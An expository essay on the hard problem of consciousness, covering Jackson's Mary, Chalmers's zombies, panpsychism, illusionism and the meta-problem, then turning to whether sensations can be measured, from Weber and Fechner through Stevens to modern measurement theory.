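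Jackson first told the story in 1982. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, gives the argument in this form:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. She doesn't know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them on her release.
3. So there are truths about people that physicalists leave out.

Everyone can agree that Mary has a new experience when she sees the tomato, and that before then there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to know. Jackson argues that she learns what other people's experiences of red had been like all along. Whether she could have imagined this doesn't matter, because he claims only that she didn't know it. Nor did she overlook something that followed from what she knew, so she won't say that she could have worked it out in the room if she had been better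 at logic.

More than a thousand papers have been written on Mary, according to *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine. Physicalists agree that Jackson's conclusion is wrong, but the encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Argument* notes that they disagree about where the mistake is.

Paul Churchland objects that the argument would refute dualism too. A dualist could lecture Mary about nonphysical experiences over the black-and-white television, and she would still learn something when she saw a red tomato. Jackson replies that Mary can learn all of physics from such lectures, but he sees no reason to think she could learn everything about experiences that way. The dualist therefore never claimed that the lectures taught her everything.

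A physicalist might question whether the lectures could cover everything physical. If seeing red is a brain state, perhaps nobody can fully know what that state is like without being in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* mentions a related approach, on which Mary's case is a problem for "objectivism" (roughly, the view that an objective description can convey every fact) and not for physicalism. Her case would then show that we can't learn everything from a textbook, even if the world is entirely physical.

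David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argue that Mary gains abilities rather than learning a fact when she first sees red. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognize it by looking, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill they couldn't have got from a book.

Jackson agrees that Mary gains these abilities, but doubts that they are all she gains. Suppose she once heard a lecture on whether we can know what goes on in other minds. When she sees the tomato, she thinks she now knows what other people experience. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders if she is generalizing wildly from one case. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so it seems she must be worried about a fact rather than about them. Lewis could perhaps reply that she is wondering whether her new ability lets her imagine other people's experiences correctly.

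Another objection, from Michael Tye, is that we can see far more shades of red than we can remember. Someone looking at one exact shade knows what it is like to see it, but may be unable to imagine it or pick it out a minute later. So knowing what an experience is like can't just be the ability to imagine and recognize it.

### One fact, two concepts

Another reply is that Mary could learn something even if there are no nonphysical facts. Someone may know that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri and later learn that Mark Twain was. They have learned something, but it is about the same man and the same birth. Perhaps Mary already knew the fact about seeing red as a fact about the brain, and now knows it in a new way.

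Brian Loar developed this idea in a 1990 paper, *Phenomenal States*. He compares our concepts of our own feelings with the concept a visitor to the desert might form of an unfamiliar plant. The visitor learns to recognize the plant as "one of those" without being able to name or describe it, and we recognize a kind of feeling in the same way. David Papineau thinks we do this by using the feeling itself, or a copy of it, much as we use a word when we put it in quotation marks. Philosophers call such concepts phenomenal concepts.

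Mary couldn't form a phenomenal concept of red in her room because she had never had the experience needed to form it. No amount of reasoning about neurons would get her to the thought "it feels like *that*". On this view, the explanatory gap is a real gap between two of our concepts, but there is no corresponding gap in the world.

One objection to the comparison with Twain is that if Mary has two ways of thinking about one brain state, the state may have two properties, one of them the nonphysical property she has just discovered. People who don't know that Twain was Clemens usually think of him in two ways that correspond to different facts about him, for example that he wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and that he grew up in Hannibal. Loar answers that a phenomenal concept picks out a feeling directly, not by way of some further property.

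### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that feels nothing. Chalmers set out his argument from zombies in *The Conscious Mind* in 1996:

1. We can conceive of a zombie without contradicting ourselves.
2. If we can conceive of zombies in this way, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, the physical facts don't necessitate feeling.
4. So physicalism is false.

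Chalmers thinks a world could have had all our physical facts without any feeling. He doesn't think zombies exist, or that they could exist under the actual laws of nature. Harnad's argument doesn't require zombies to be possible. He doubts that they are, and complains that nobody can explain why they couldn't exist.

Some physicalists think that zombies only seem conceivable. Others accept that we can conceive of them but deny that this shows they are possible. People could once conceive of water that wasn't H2O, even though such water is impossible.

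Saul Kripke had argued in the early 1970s that this comparison fails. Those people were really conceiving of some other liquid that looked and tasted like water, and such a liquid could have existed. We can't explain away the zombie in the same way, because something can seem just like water without being water, but a state that feels just like pain is pain. If you imagine a duplicate with no pain, you can't really have been imagining one that was in pain without feeling it.

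Loar accepts the difference but attributes it to our concepts. Our concept of pain is so unlike our concept of the brain state that we won't notice a contradiction in supposing that the brain state occurs without pain, even if both concepts refer to the same thing. If he is right, the ease of imagining a zombie is due to our concepts and is very weak evidence about what is possible.

Chalmers replied in 2007 with a dilemma about whether something could be physically just like us but lack phenomenal concepts. If it could, physicalists can't explain those concepts. If it couldn't, then zombies, which are physically just like us but have no feelings, would have the concepts too. Zombies know nothing about feelings, because they don't have any, so having the concepts can't be what explains our knowledge of feelings. A physicalist can answer that our concepts and our feelings are both physical,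 so a physical duplicate of us would have both. Saying that the duplicate has no feelings to know about assumes that zombies are possible, which is the point in dispute.

Block and Stalnaker argue that we accept that water is H2O because of what this explains, without deducing it. Physicalists can reply that we could accept that pain is a brain state in the same way, and that zombies would then be as impossible as H2O that isn't water. Chalmers and Jackson answered in 2001 that someone who knew enough about how H2O behaves, and about their own surroundings, could work out that it is water. If so, the identity of pain with a brain state would still be unusual, because no such information seems to let anyone work out that pain is a brain state.

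Neither side has a decisive argument. Someone who already accepts that pain is a brain state has little reason to trust their ability to imagine zombies as a guide to what is possible. But Chalmers is right that we can usually say more about how an identity could be true than we can about this one.

### Is there more to matter than physics describes?

Chalmers has another argument that doesn't mention zombies. He put it this way in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature* in 2003:

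1. Physicists describe the world in terms of structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change.
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only more facts about structure and dynamics.
3. Facts about feeling aren't just facts about structure and dynamics.
4. So we can't deduce facts about feeling from physics.

An electron's charge, for example, makes it repel other electrons and affects how it moves in a magnetic field. Physicists have very exact equations for this, but the equations describe only how charged things behave. The argument supports only the conclusion that physics can't explain feeling. To conclude that feeling isn't physical, we would also have to assume that there is nothing more to matter than its structure and dynamics.

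Feelings also have a structure. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and pains can be stronger or weaker. Chalmers agrees that scientists could explain these relations, but doubts that they are all there is to experience, since it seems that one person's color experiences could be swapped relative to another's while the relations among them stayed the same. Loar and Papineau would reply that an experience could be entirely structural even if our phenomenal concept of it isn't a concept of a structure. On either view, we couldn't deduce the feeling from its structure.

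The philosopher Galen Strawson accepts the point about physics. In his first comment on Harnad's 2011 essay, he concludes from it that the hard problem rests on the false assumption that we know enough about the nature of the physical to see why experience couldn't be physical. Harnad replies that he is happy for feeling to be physical, but his question is how and why we feel.

In his second, more ambitious comment, Strawson argues that the simplest view is panpsychism, on which everything physical is experiential. He assumes that everything is physical and that experience is real, so at least some of the physical world must be experience. As Bertrand Russell pointed out, physics describes the structure of matter but not what matter is in itself. Strawson claims that nobody has evidence that anything nonexperiential exists, and he thinks experience couldn't arise from something wholly without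 it. If he is right, physicists who talk about energy are talking about experience without knowing it.

Harnad objects that this makes feeling a fifth fundamental force that doesn't do anything. He argues that we accept electromagnetism as basic because it explains so much, whereas calling feeling basic is only an excuse for not explaining it. He also complains of a "mereological nightmare", a problem about how parts make up a whole. If every particle has a little experience, it is hard to see how billions of them could add up to one person's toothache. Strawson concedes that this is a problem and recommends reading William James.

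Harnad's comparison with a force isn't quite fair. Strawson thinks feeling is the stuff that has the four known forces, not a fifth force, so it would have plenty of effects. But Harnad is right that we learn little from this about the feelings we actually have. Strawson himself admits that his view offers no prospect of a useful, detailed explanation. It wouldn't help anyone understand why a burn hurts when so much else that goes on in the body isn't felt. We also have no evidence that stones feel, even if we have no evidence against it.

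### Could an idle feeling make us talk about it?

In his 1982 paper *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson thought that Mary had discovered qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and that they are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have causes but no effects on the physical world. They could still have evolved as a by-product, like the weight of a polar bear's coat. The weight does the bear no good, but evolution couldn't easily have made the coat so warm without it.

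This creates a problem for Jackson. When Mary sees the tomato, she may well say "So that's what red is like!" If qualia have no effects, the redness of her experience did not help cause her to say it, and she would have said the same thing if the tomato had looked like nothing to her. Likewise, the pain of a burn would not help cause the person at the stove to say that it hurts, and Jackson's own experiences would not have influenced what he wrote in his paper.

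Chalmers has the same problem, because his zombie twin would also write *The Conscious Mind* and would appear to mean it. He answers at length in the book that we know our experiences by direct acquaintance, not through their effects on us, and that having an experience is itself our evidence for it. This may explain how he can be justified in believing that he feels, but it doesn't give feeling any part in causing him to write about it, which he admits is strange. He has also considered views like Strawson's, on which feeling is inside matter and does the causing.

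Jackson later became a physicalist. If physical processes in the brain cause everything Mary says and remembers about red, her amazement gives no reason to believe in anything nonphysical. In his 2003 paper *Mind and Illusion*, he explains her amazement by saying that seeing red is a way of representing the world. Mary is in that kind of state for the first time and mistakes it for an encounter with a new kind of property. He now thinks she really gains roughly what Lewis and Nemirow said she does.

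The objection applies to Harnad, who is certain that he feels but also says that feeling is superfluous in any explanation of what we do. Writing an essay about feeling is one of the things he does. He can say that his brain causes both the feeling and the essay, which would explain why he is right when he writes that he feels. But then a complete account of doing would explain every word he has written about the hard problem without any reference to the feeling itself. The objection does not apply to Nagel, who never said that feelings have no effects, or to anyone who thinks that pain is a brain state with the usual effects of brain states.

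## Could science explain why feeling seems inexplicable?

If a complete account of doing would explain what Harnad writes about the hard problem, it would also explain why Tyndall thought the chasm was impassable. Some philosophers and scientists want to set aside the question of why a burn hurts and first ask why people are so sure that no account of the brain could answer it.

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) calls the question of why feeling seems inexplicable the meta-problem. He counts it among the easy problems, because saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behavior, and some mechanism presumably produces it. He asks for an explanation in "topic-neutral" terms, which don't mention consciousness. People may have noticed that feeling really is hard to explain, but anyone who gave that as the reason for the remark would first have to explain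 feeling.

### Treating reports as data

Daniel Dennett had already proposed a way to study what people say about their experiences without first deciding whether it is true. He called it heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of someone else. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, describes it roughly like this:

1. Record what the subjects say, along with their button presses, brain activity and surroundings.
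2. Interpret the sounds they make as speech acts, such as assertions and answers.
3. Work out from these what each subject believes about their own experience. This gives a catalogue of how things seem to that person.
4. Stay neutral about whether the beliefs are true, and look for an explanation of why the person has them.

Dennett admits that this can be creepy. If you burst into his lab to warn him that the building was on fire, he would write down that you believed it was and ask what that was like for you.

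He insists that psychologists already work this way. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. Most people said they imagined turning one of the objects around. The time they took to answer rose steadily with the angle, by about a second for every 60 degrees in practiced subjects. The timings fitted what people said, but Zenon Pylyshyn and others proposed different explanations for them, and researchers were still arguing about it three decades later.

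Levine objects that a theory must account for conscious experiences themselves, not just our judgments about them. Dennett replies that if you have experiences you don't believe you have, they are as hidden from you as from the experimenter. If you believe you have experiences that you don't have, the belief is what needs explaining. For example, most people think they see in detail right out to the edge of their vision, but they do badly when asked to identify a playing card held out to one side.

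Others think Dennett is too neutral. In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, Velmans defends a rival method in which researchers accept people's reports of their experiences unless they have a particular reason to doubt them. Dennett challenged his critics to name one experiment that their method allowed and his ruled out. Chalmers conceded that both methods could accommodate the same experiments, but said they differ over how to interpret the results.

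Harnad raises a more basic objection in *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness* (2001), an almost line-by-line response to a draft of Dennett's. His objection doesn't depend on whether people's reports are accurate. He argues that even if Dennett could count a toothache itself as data, and it correlated perfectly with some brain state, Dennett could predict every toothache and still have no idea why any of them was felt. Harnad calls this "lie-detector science".

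Harnad is right that heterophenomenology doesn't explain feeling, and Dennett agrees that it only organizes the data for later explanation. But Dennett wants to explain why people hold the beliefs they do about their feelings, including Harnad's belief that something has been left out. Harnad gives no reason to think that this can't be done.

### Why would a brain puzzle itself?

Any intelligent system, including a robot, would need to keep track of its own states, but it wouldn't need to know how its circuits produced them. In 1968, the philosopher David Armstrong used this kind of ignorance to explain why feeling seems inexplicable. He compared it to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head. The audience doesn't see a head, so she seems not to have one. In the same way, we don't notice that a pain is a brain process, so we think we have noticed that it isn't one.

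Chalmers points out that people don't usually make this mistake. When someone at a concert blocks your view of another person's head, you don't think the other person is headless. We also don't notice that our beliefs are brain processes, yet people hardly ever find the belief that Paris is in France deeply mysterious. He uses the example of belief against several proposals. If the puzzle about pain comes from the way we know our own states, we should be about as puzzled by beliefs, which we seem to know in much the same way.

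He has a similar complaint about Loar's comparison between recognizing a feeling and recognizing a desert plant. People who learn to recognize the plant don't then wonder how it could be physical.

Derk Pereboom's proposal does better. He starts from color. An animal benefits from seeing which things are alike, but its visual system has very little information about the physics of surfaces. So vision presents a tomato as having a simple quality, redness, which nothing in the tomato quite matches. Pereboom suggests that introspection does the same with our own brain states, presenting something very complicated as a simple quality of feeling. Chalmers thinks this might also explain why beliefs are less puzzling. A belief has a complex content, such as that the cat is on the mat, so the brain may not need to invent a simple quality to keep track of it.

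The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a related theory that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Chalmers suspects that the brain may be simplifying its relation to everything it represents, including things it isn't attending to.

All these proposals have trouble explaining why many people can accept that tomatoes aren't really red in the way they look, but very few can accept that burns don't really hurt in the way they seem to. The philosopher François Kammerer has pressed this point, which Chalmers calls the resistance problem. Chalmers thinks several of the proposals are probably part of the answer, but that none is enough yet.

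### Two ways of thinking

Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff, in *The genuine problem of consciousness*, trace the puzzle to the way the brain divides up its work. They imagine a robot called René, after Descartes, with two separate learning systems. He uses one to understand physical objects and the other to deal with fellow robots and track his own internal states. Each system develops its own concepts, and René cannot translate between them. He would be inclined to think that minds and objects belong to different worlds, even though he is entirely a machine. If someone persuaded him that his internal states were physical, he still wouldn't see how they could be.

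There is some evidence that we are like René. Autistic people can have difficulty with social reasoning but not with mechanical reasoning. Brain scans show that thinking about ourselves and thinking about others activate similar regions, which differ from those involved in solving problems and attending to the outside world. Fox and colleagues found in 2005 that even when people were resting, activity in regions devoted to external attention was negatively correlated with activity in regions devoted to internal attention. Jack and colleagues suggest that each way of thinking may inhibit the other, so when we think about a mind, we tend to turn off the parts of the brain we use to think about mechanisms.

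They also have an answer to the problem about belief. We say that a computer is "trying to print" while knowing that it is a machine, so thinking of something as having goals and beliefs doesn't seem to interfere much with thinking of it as a mechanism. They think it is harder to see something as both a mechanism and a being that feels, which would explain why pain puzzles us more than belief.

But this falls far short of showing that the brain's division of labor causes the puzzle. The people in the resting scans weren't trying to understand how neurons could produce pain, and a negative correlation doesn't show that one system suppresses the other. The evidence would be stronger if people in whom the two systems interfered less also found the hard problem less baffling.

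Jack and colleagues conclude that the hard problem is an illusion and that the gap is in our thinking, not in the world, but the evidence doesn't establish this. We might have evolved two systems because it was convenient, just as René's designers found it convenient to build two, but we might also have them because minds and mechanisms really are different kinds of thing.

### Does everyone find feeling puzzling?

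If the puzzle comes from the way human brains are built, it should be common among people who have never studied philosophy. Chalmers reviews the evidence and finds surprisingly little on this question. The many studies of "intuitive dualism" mostly test whether people think a self could move to another body or survive death, which someone could believe without ever having wondered why burns hurt.

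In a 2018 study, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people how hard various things would be for science to explain. Participants rated things as relatively hard if they were tied to subjective experience, or if a person seems to know about them in a way nobody else can. This suggests that lay people share some of the puzzlement about feeling, although thinking that something is hard for science to explain is much weaker than thinking that no physical account could ever explain it.

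Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found in 2010 that the ordinary people they asked were much more likely to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. They concluded that most people have no single idea of feeling that covers both, and so lack the idea that is supposed to generate the hard problem. Chalmers replies that "see" can just mean detecting something, which a robot with a camera can do, whereas "pain" more strongly suggests the feeling. His reading seems reasonable, but even if it is wrong, people could be puzzled about pain without having a general idea of feeling that also covers how red looks.

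Not all philosophers find feeling puzzling. In a survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, 56 percent endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27 percent rejected it. Sixteen percent thought zombies were inconceivable. These are considered opinions, and a physicalist may well find dualism intuitive and still reject it. But an explanation of the puzzle should also account for people who don't find dualism intuitive at all, if there are any. In 2018, Chalmers knew of no experiments on whether lay people can conceive of zombies or think that Mary learns something.

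### Gurus and backscratching

Another possibility is that feeling seems inexplicable because the science has been poor. To judge that something is hard to explain, you need an idea of what an explanation would look like and a candidate that falls short of it. Lau and Michel argue in *A socio-historical take on the meta-problem of consciousness* that philosophers have demanded too much of an explanation and chosen their candidates carelessly. Pain unsurprisingly seems mysterious when the proposed explanation is "C-fiber firing", just as electricity would to someone who agreed with Thales that everything is made of water.

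Lau and Michel blame a vicious cycle for the shortage of better candidates. For much of the twentieth century, consciousness was a taboo subject in psychology, and most of the people who dared to work on it had very secure reputations. Several had won Nobel Prizes for other work. Lau and Michel call these researchers "gurus" and think many of them wanted one last revolutionary discovery. John Eccles, for example, did decades of careful work on synapses, then proposed that the mind acts on the brain in a way similar to a quantum probability field.

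Gurus attract supporters, often from other fields, and the two groups raise each other's standing. Lau and Michel call this "backscratching", citing Eccles's partnership with the philosopher Karl Popper. It leaves few people both able and inclined to criticize the guru's ideas. Peer review suffers, the field loses its reputation and funding, and the subject stays taboo. Meanwhile, researchers neglect smaller questions, such as why people don't report seeing an image when another quickly follows it.

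Lau and Michel argue from historical examples chosen to illustrate each step, and they don't measure how common such cases are. Their account may well help to explain why progress has been slow, and slow progress could make any subject look more mysterious than it is. It explains less convincingly where the puzzle came from, because the puzzle is older than twentieth-century funding decisions. In 1714 Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, so that you could walk inside. He wrote that you would find parts pushing one another, and never anything to explain a perception.

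### If we can explain the belief, is it false?

Illusionists think that if one of these accounts, or some mixture of them, is right, we could stop looking for an explanation of feeling. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares feeling to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects with the mind. If someone seemed to have this power, we could revise physics to make room for it, look for a known force that would account for it, or work out how they did the trick. Frankish recommends the third approach for feeling.

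Frankish accepts that people have sensations, and that a burn makes them cry out and remember the stove. But he denies that the sensation has a quality of hurting, either as one of its physical properties or as something beyond its physical properties and effects. He thinks introspection misrepresents a complicated physical state as having this quality. Many physicalists hold a weaker view, that the hurting is real and we are wrong only about some of its features, such as its being private or impossible to describe. Frankish and Chalmers agree that the weaker view doesn't solve the hard problem, because we would still want to know why the burn hurts.

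Chalmers sets out the best argument for illusionism, although he doesn't accept it. Philosophers call it a debunking argument:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

People have argued in the same way about God. If psychologists could fully explain why people believe in God without referring to any god, the belief could be true only by luck. Such arguments are meant to remove our reason for believing in God or in feelings, not to prove that there is no God or that nobody feels anything. An illusionist can then say that a theory without feelings is simpler.

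A lot depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could in principle explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing particles, light and neurons, without ever mentioning a table. This would be no reason to doubt that the table exists, because some of those particles make up the table and help cause your belief. So for the argument to work, the explanation must do more than leave out the word "consciousness". Feeling must play no part in causing the belief, and must not be part of what the explanation describes.

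This makes the argument strongest against people who think feeling has no effects, as Jackson did in 1982. It is much weaker against Strawson, or against physicalists who think pain is a brain state, because on their views the pain helps cause the belief.

Chalmers also replies that a belief about one's own pain is partly made up of the pain, so no explanation of the belief could be independent of it. He further relies on his claim that we are directly acquainted with our feelings. Frankish objects that acquaintance is no use to us unless the brain also represents the feeling, since otherwise we couldn't remember or talk about it, and any representation might be mistaken. We could then be directly acquainted with our pain and still have no special authority when we said so.

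Chalmers admits to some discomfort here, because if the structure of our brains is enough to explain why we say that we feel, it looks like a lucky coincidence that we also feel. He thinks the best way to avoid the coincidence is to find a view on which feeling itself carries out the processes that make us talk about it.

Frankish has a second argument, also meant to work against physicalists. He argues that when something can't be explained in physical terms and appears only from one point of view, it is usually most likely an illusion. If so, the explanatory gap and Mary's surprise are at least as much evidence against feelings as they are evidence for something nonphysical. This is a clever use of the dualist's evidence, but it gives us a reason to doubt that burns hurt only if we could be wrong about whether they do.

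A more modest conclusion is easier to defend. An account like Jack and colleagues' could weaken our trust in the intuition that feeling can't be physical, without weakening our belief that burns hurt. This would help physicalists such as Papineau, who think that pain is a brain state and that we find this very hard to believe, but it wouldn't explain why that brain state hurts.

### Can something only seem to hurt?

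Many critics think illusionism fails before any evidence is considered. A straight stick can look bent in water, but it is hard to see how a burn could seem to hurt without hurting. Harnad puts this as an equation, "seems = feels-like". If it seems to me that I am in pain, I feel something, and he wants to know how and why I feel it. He adds that a creature without feelings couldn't even believe it had them, and could only contain sentences to that effect, as a book can.

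In *The Consciousness Deniers*, published in The New York Review of Books, Strawson calls the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim ever made. He argues that any illusion of having an experience is already an experience. Karak (2024) similarly objects in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?* that the illusions themselves seem a certain way to us.

Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Strawson had misrepresented his main claim by suggesting that, if Dennett were right, no one would ever really have suffered. Dennett says conscious experience exists, but not in the sense Strawson insists on. Many people who think about experience decide that they are directly acquainted with special inner qualities, and Dennett calls this belief "a philosopher's illusion".

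Frankish replies to the argument by distinguishing two meanings of "seem". If seeming to be in pain means having a feeling just like pain, then nobody can seem to be in pain without feeling anything. But illusionists mean that the brain represents itself as having such a feeling, and it can do this without having one, just as a novel can describe a dragon without containing one. He also denies that the illusion needs an observer inside the head to be fooled by it. Many separate processes in the brain react to the representation, and none of them has to feel anything.

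This shows that illusionism doesn't contradict itself. It doesn't make the view much easier to believe, because burns hurt, unlike descriptions of them. Frankish would say that our mistake is to imagine a bare description. The representation of a burn also affects attention, emotion and memory in many ways, and he thinks that if we understood all these effects, we couldn't clearly imagine a creature that had them but lacked an inner life like ours. He admits that this is easy to say, and that illusionists still have to explain how it could be true.

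Critics say that feeling is a plain fact that any theory has to explain. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to commentators, Frankish says that this assumes what is in dispute. Everyone agrees that there is something we call conscious experience, and the question is whether it involves real qualities of feeling or only the illusion of them. This is a fair point about debate, but most people are more certain that burns hurt than of any premise in the case for illusionism. They could reasonably conclude that one of the premises is false, even if they couldn't say which.

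In *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that physicalists ought to be illusionists, but he rejects physicalism, partly because he thinks physicalist illusionism undermines our grounds for believing in the physical world. Frankish could answer that scientists rely on the information their senses give them, which can be accurate whether or not it comes with any quality of feeling.

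Frankish suggests that we build a detailed theory of the illusion and then see whether we still want to insist that something is missing. Harnad has said that an explanation of how and why a pinch hurts would change his mind, but a theory of why he believes that it hurts, however good, would not be such an explanation.

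## Can the strength or quality of a feeling be measured?

Harnad and Frankish disagree about whether a burn has a quality of hurting, but neither would be surprised if people rated a deep burn 8 out of 10 and a mild one 3. If these ratings measure only what people say, then feeling itself has not been measured, which is the third step in the case against cognitive science.

Immanuel Kant questioned in 1786 whether inner states could be measured. He thought that a subject was properly a science only if mathematics applied to it, and he denied that mathematics applied to inner states in the way psychologists would need. He also worried that observing your own mind changes what you observe. Commentators have often concluded that Kant left no room for measuring inner states, but Kraus argues in *Quantifying Inner Experience* that Kant's own principles do allow it.

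Gustav Fechner, who came to psychology from physics, set out to do the measuring.

### Fechner's unit of sensation

Fechner started from experiments by the physiologist Ernst Weber. People who lifted two weights one after the other could tell them apart if they differed by about a fortieth. So someone holding 1,000 grams would notice an extra 25 grams, but someone holding 2,000 grams would need an extra 50. Weber's law is that the smallest noticeable increase is a fixed fraction of the starting stimulus. Luce and Suppes note in *Representational Measurement Theory* that the law is roughly true for the loudness of white noise well above the faintest audible level, but not for pure tones.

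Weber's law is about what people notice. Fechner wanted a law about how strong the sensation is, which he presented in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860). Textbooks usually derive it as follows, where I0 is the weakest stimulus a person can feel and c is Weber's fraction:

1. The first stimulus noticeably stronger than I0 is I0(1 + c). After n such steps, the stimulus is I = I0(1 + c)^n.
2. Suppose every just noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation, and call that amount one unit. The sensation is zero at I0, so after n steps S = n.
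3. Taking logarithms in line 1 gives n = log(I/I0) / log(1 + c).
4. So S = k log(I/I0), where k = 1/log(1 + c).

If c is a tenth, doubling a stimulus takes a little over seven steps, whether it starts at 10 or at 1,000, so every doubling adds the same amount of sensation.

Weber's experiments show that people notice each step, but not that each step feels equally big, so they don't support line 2. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) point out in *The Fechnerian Idea* that Fechner's own derivations didn't use this assumption. He assumed that how different two stimuli feel depends only on the ratio between them, and that felt differences add up. For example, the difference between a faint sound and a loud one is the difference from faint to medium plus the difference from medium to loud. Since the ratios multiply while the felt differences add, the two are related by a logarithm, which turns multiplication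 into addition. This derivation is neater, but it still takes for granted that felt differences add up.

Fechner thought astronomy supported his law. Astronomers had long sorted stars by eye into "magnitudes" that seemed equally far apart in brightness. When others later measured the light, they found roughly equal ratios between neighboring classes, as the law requires. Joseph Jastrow found that the fit was imperfect because the ratio changed steadily from one end of the scale to the other.

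William James asked in 1890 why a small addition to a weak sensation shouldn't be as noticeable as a large addition to a strong one. If each noticeable step multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount, Weber's law leads to a different equation, S = kI^n, which is the power law that the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1957.

According to RIT's *Stevens' Power Law*, Stevens proposed his power law after dozens of experiments with direct methods such as magnitude estimation, in which people give a number to how strong something seems. His exponent for brightness was about 0.33, so doubling the light multiplies the reported brightness by 2^0.33, or about 1.26. For electric shock it was about 3.5, so doubling the current multiplies the reported shock by about 11. For the length of a line it was 1, so doubling the length doubles the reported length.

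There is little reason to treat these exponents as constants of nature. Ross (1997) reviewed the field and found little agreement about them. Lockhead (1992) reported that changing the range of stimuli could change people's judgments by a factor of six, and that changing the range of responses could change the slope of the power function by a factor of three.

The numbers aren't arbitrary either. Ross describes how Ward compared pairs of senses and found that the sense with the larger exponent had the smaller Weber fraction, in nearly the same proportion. We would expect roughly this from James's suggestion, if a noticeable step multiplies the sensation by about the same factor in every sense. The relationship holds only when researchers keep most features of the context fixed.

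### Does a bright light contain a dim one?

A two-meter plank contains two one-meter planks, so it is clear what "twice as long" means. James thought strong sensations don't contain weaker ones in this way. Our feeling of pink isn't part of our feeling of scarlet, and the glare of an arc lamp doesn't seem to have a candle's glow inside it. When we call one light twice as bright as another, he said, we mean that the gap between them seems about as big as the gap between the dimmer one and no light at all.

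The physiologist Johannes von Kries had already objected to comparing the gaps. In an 1882 paper, *Ueber die Messung intensiver Grössen und über das sogenannte psychophysische Gesetz* ("On the measurement of intensive magnitudes and the so-called psychophysical law"), he argued that it makes no sense to equate a step between two dim lights with a step between two bright ones until we decide what will count as equal. He thought this decision was a convention, and that the debate over Fechner's logarithm was therefore only about words.

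Von Kries thought the claim that one conversation was ten times as boring as another had no definite meaning. In his view it wasn't even false, unlike the claim that all the liquid water on Earth weighs 100 kilograms.

Von Kries's objection to Fechner had nothing to do with sensations being private. Eduard Zeller, another critic of Fechner, had complained that psychology lacked fixed standards of measurement, and von Kries defended psychologists against this sort of complaint. He replied that it doesn't matter if we can compare sensations only with other sensations, because we also measure lengths only by other lengths.

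Fechner was unmoved by philosophical attempts to refute him, which he called "mere writing in the sand" in his last paper on the subject, published in 1887 and translated as *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1987). He said that if the difference in brightness between A and B looks equal to the difference between B and C, then the difference between A and C is twice as big as either, because that is what we mean by "twice as big".

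Physicists joined the debate in the 1930s, when the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee, usually called the Ferguson Committee, to consider whether "quantitative estimates of sensory events" were possible. By its final report in 1940, the members who weren't psychologists had concluded that psychophysicists were not measuring anything, because nobody had shown that sensations could be added. One of them, the physicist Norman Campbell, wondered why psychologists wouldn't accept this conclusion, which he thought obvious. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes Stevens's retort that Campbell might as well have asked why the psychologist doesn't "give up and go quietly off to limbo".

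Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, redefined measurement as any assignment of numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Sensations can be measured under this definition, but it is so broad that numbering football players' shirts also counts as measurement.

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks this did lasting damage. For *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he checked how 44 books from a university psychology library defined measurement. Thirty-nine followed Stevens's formula, and none came close to the definition physicists use, which is finding the ratio between a magnitude and a unit of the same kind.

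Michell treats whether sensations have quantity as an open question for experiment. He objects that psychologists from Fechner onward assumed they do. One possible experiment uses two sets of three shades of gray, labeled A, B, C and D, E, F. Suppose a person judges that the gap from A to B equals the gap from D to E, and that the gap from B to C equals the gap from E to F. If felt differences add up, the person should also judge that the gap from A to C equals the gap from D to F.

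People could fail this test. So Fechner was wrong to think that his principle was true by definition, and von Kries seems to have been wrong to think that no facts were involved.

### How far can an ordering take us?

Luce and Suppes agree with the physicists of the 1940s that the ordinary model for measuring length and weight doesn't suit sensations, but they don't think this rules out every other model. Physicists measure temperature even though it doesn't fit the ordinary model either. They can add two lengths by laying rods end to end, but they can't add temperatures in a similar way, since pouring together two cups of water at 20°C doesn't produce water at 40°C.

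Modern measurement theorists ask what people's judgments must be like for numbers to represent them, and how much the numbers could change and still represent them accurately. To rank pains, for example, a person must be able to compare any two of them, and the comparisons must be consistent. If a burn hurts at least as much as a bruise, and the bruise at least as much as a scratch, then the burn must hurt at least as much as the scratch. Numbers can then represent the ranking, but 1, 5 and 100 represent it as well as 1, 2 and 3.

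| Type of scale | What we could change without losing information | Familiar example | What it would let us say about pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Everything except the order | Places in a race | The burn hurts more than the bruise |
| Interval | The unit and the zero point | Temperature in °C | The pain eased as much on Monday as on Tuesday |
| Ratio | The unit only | Length, age | The burn hurts twice as much as the bruise |

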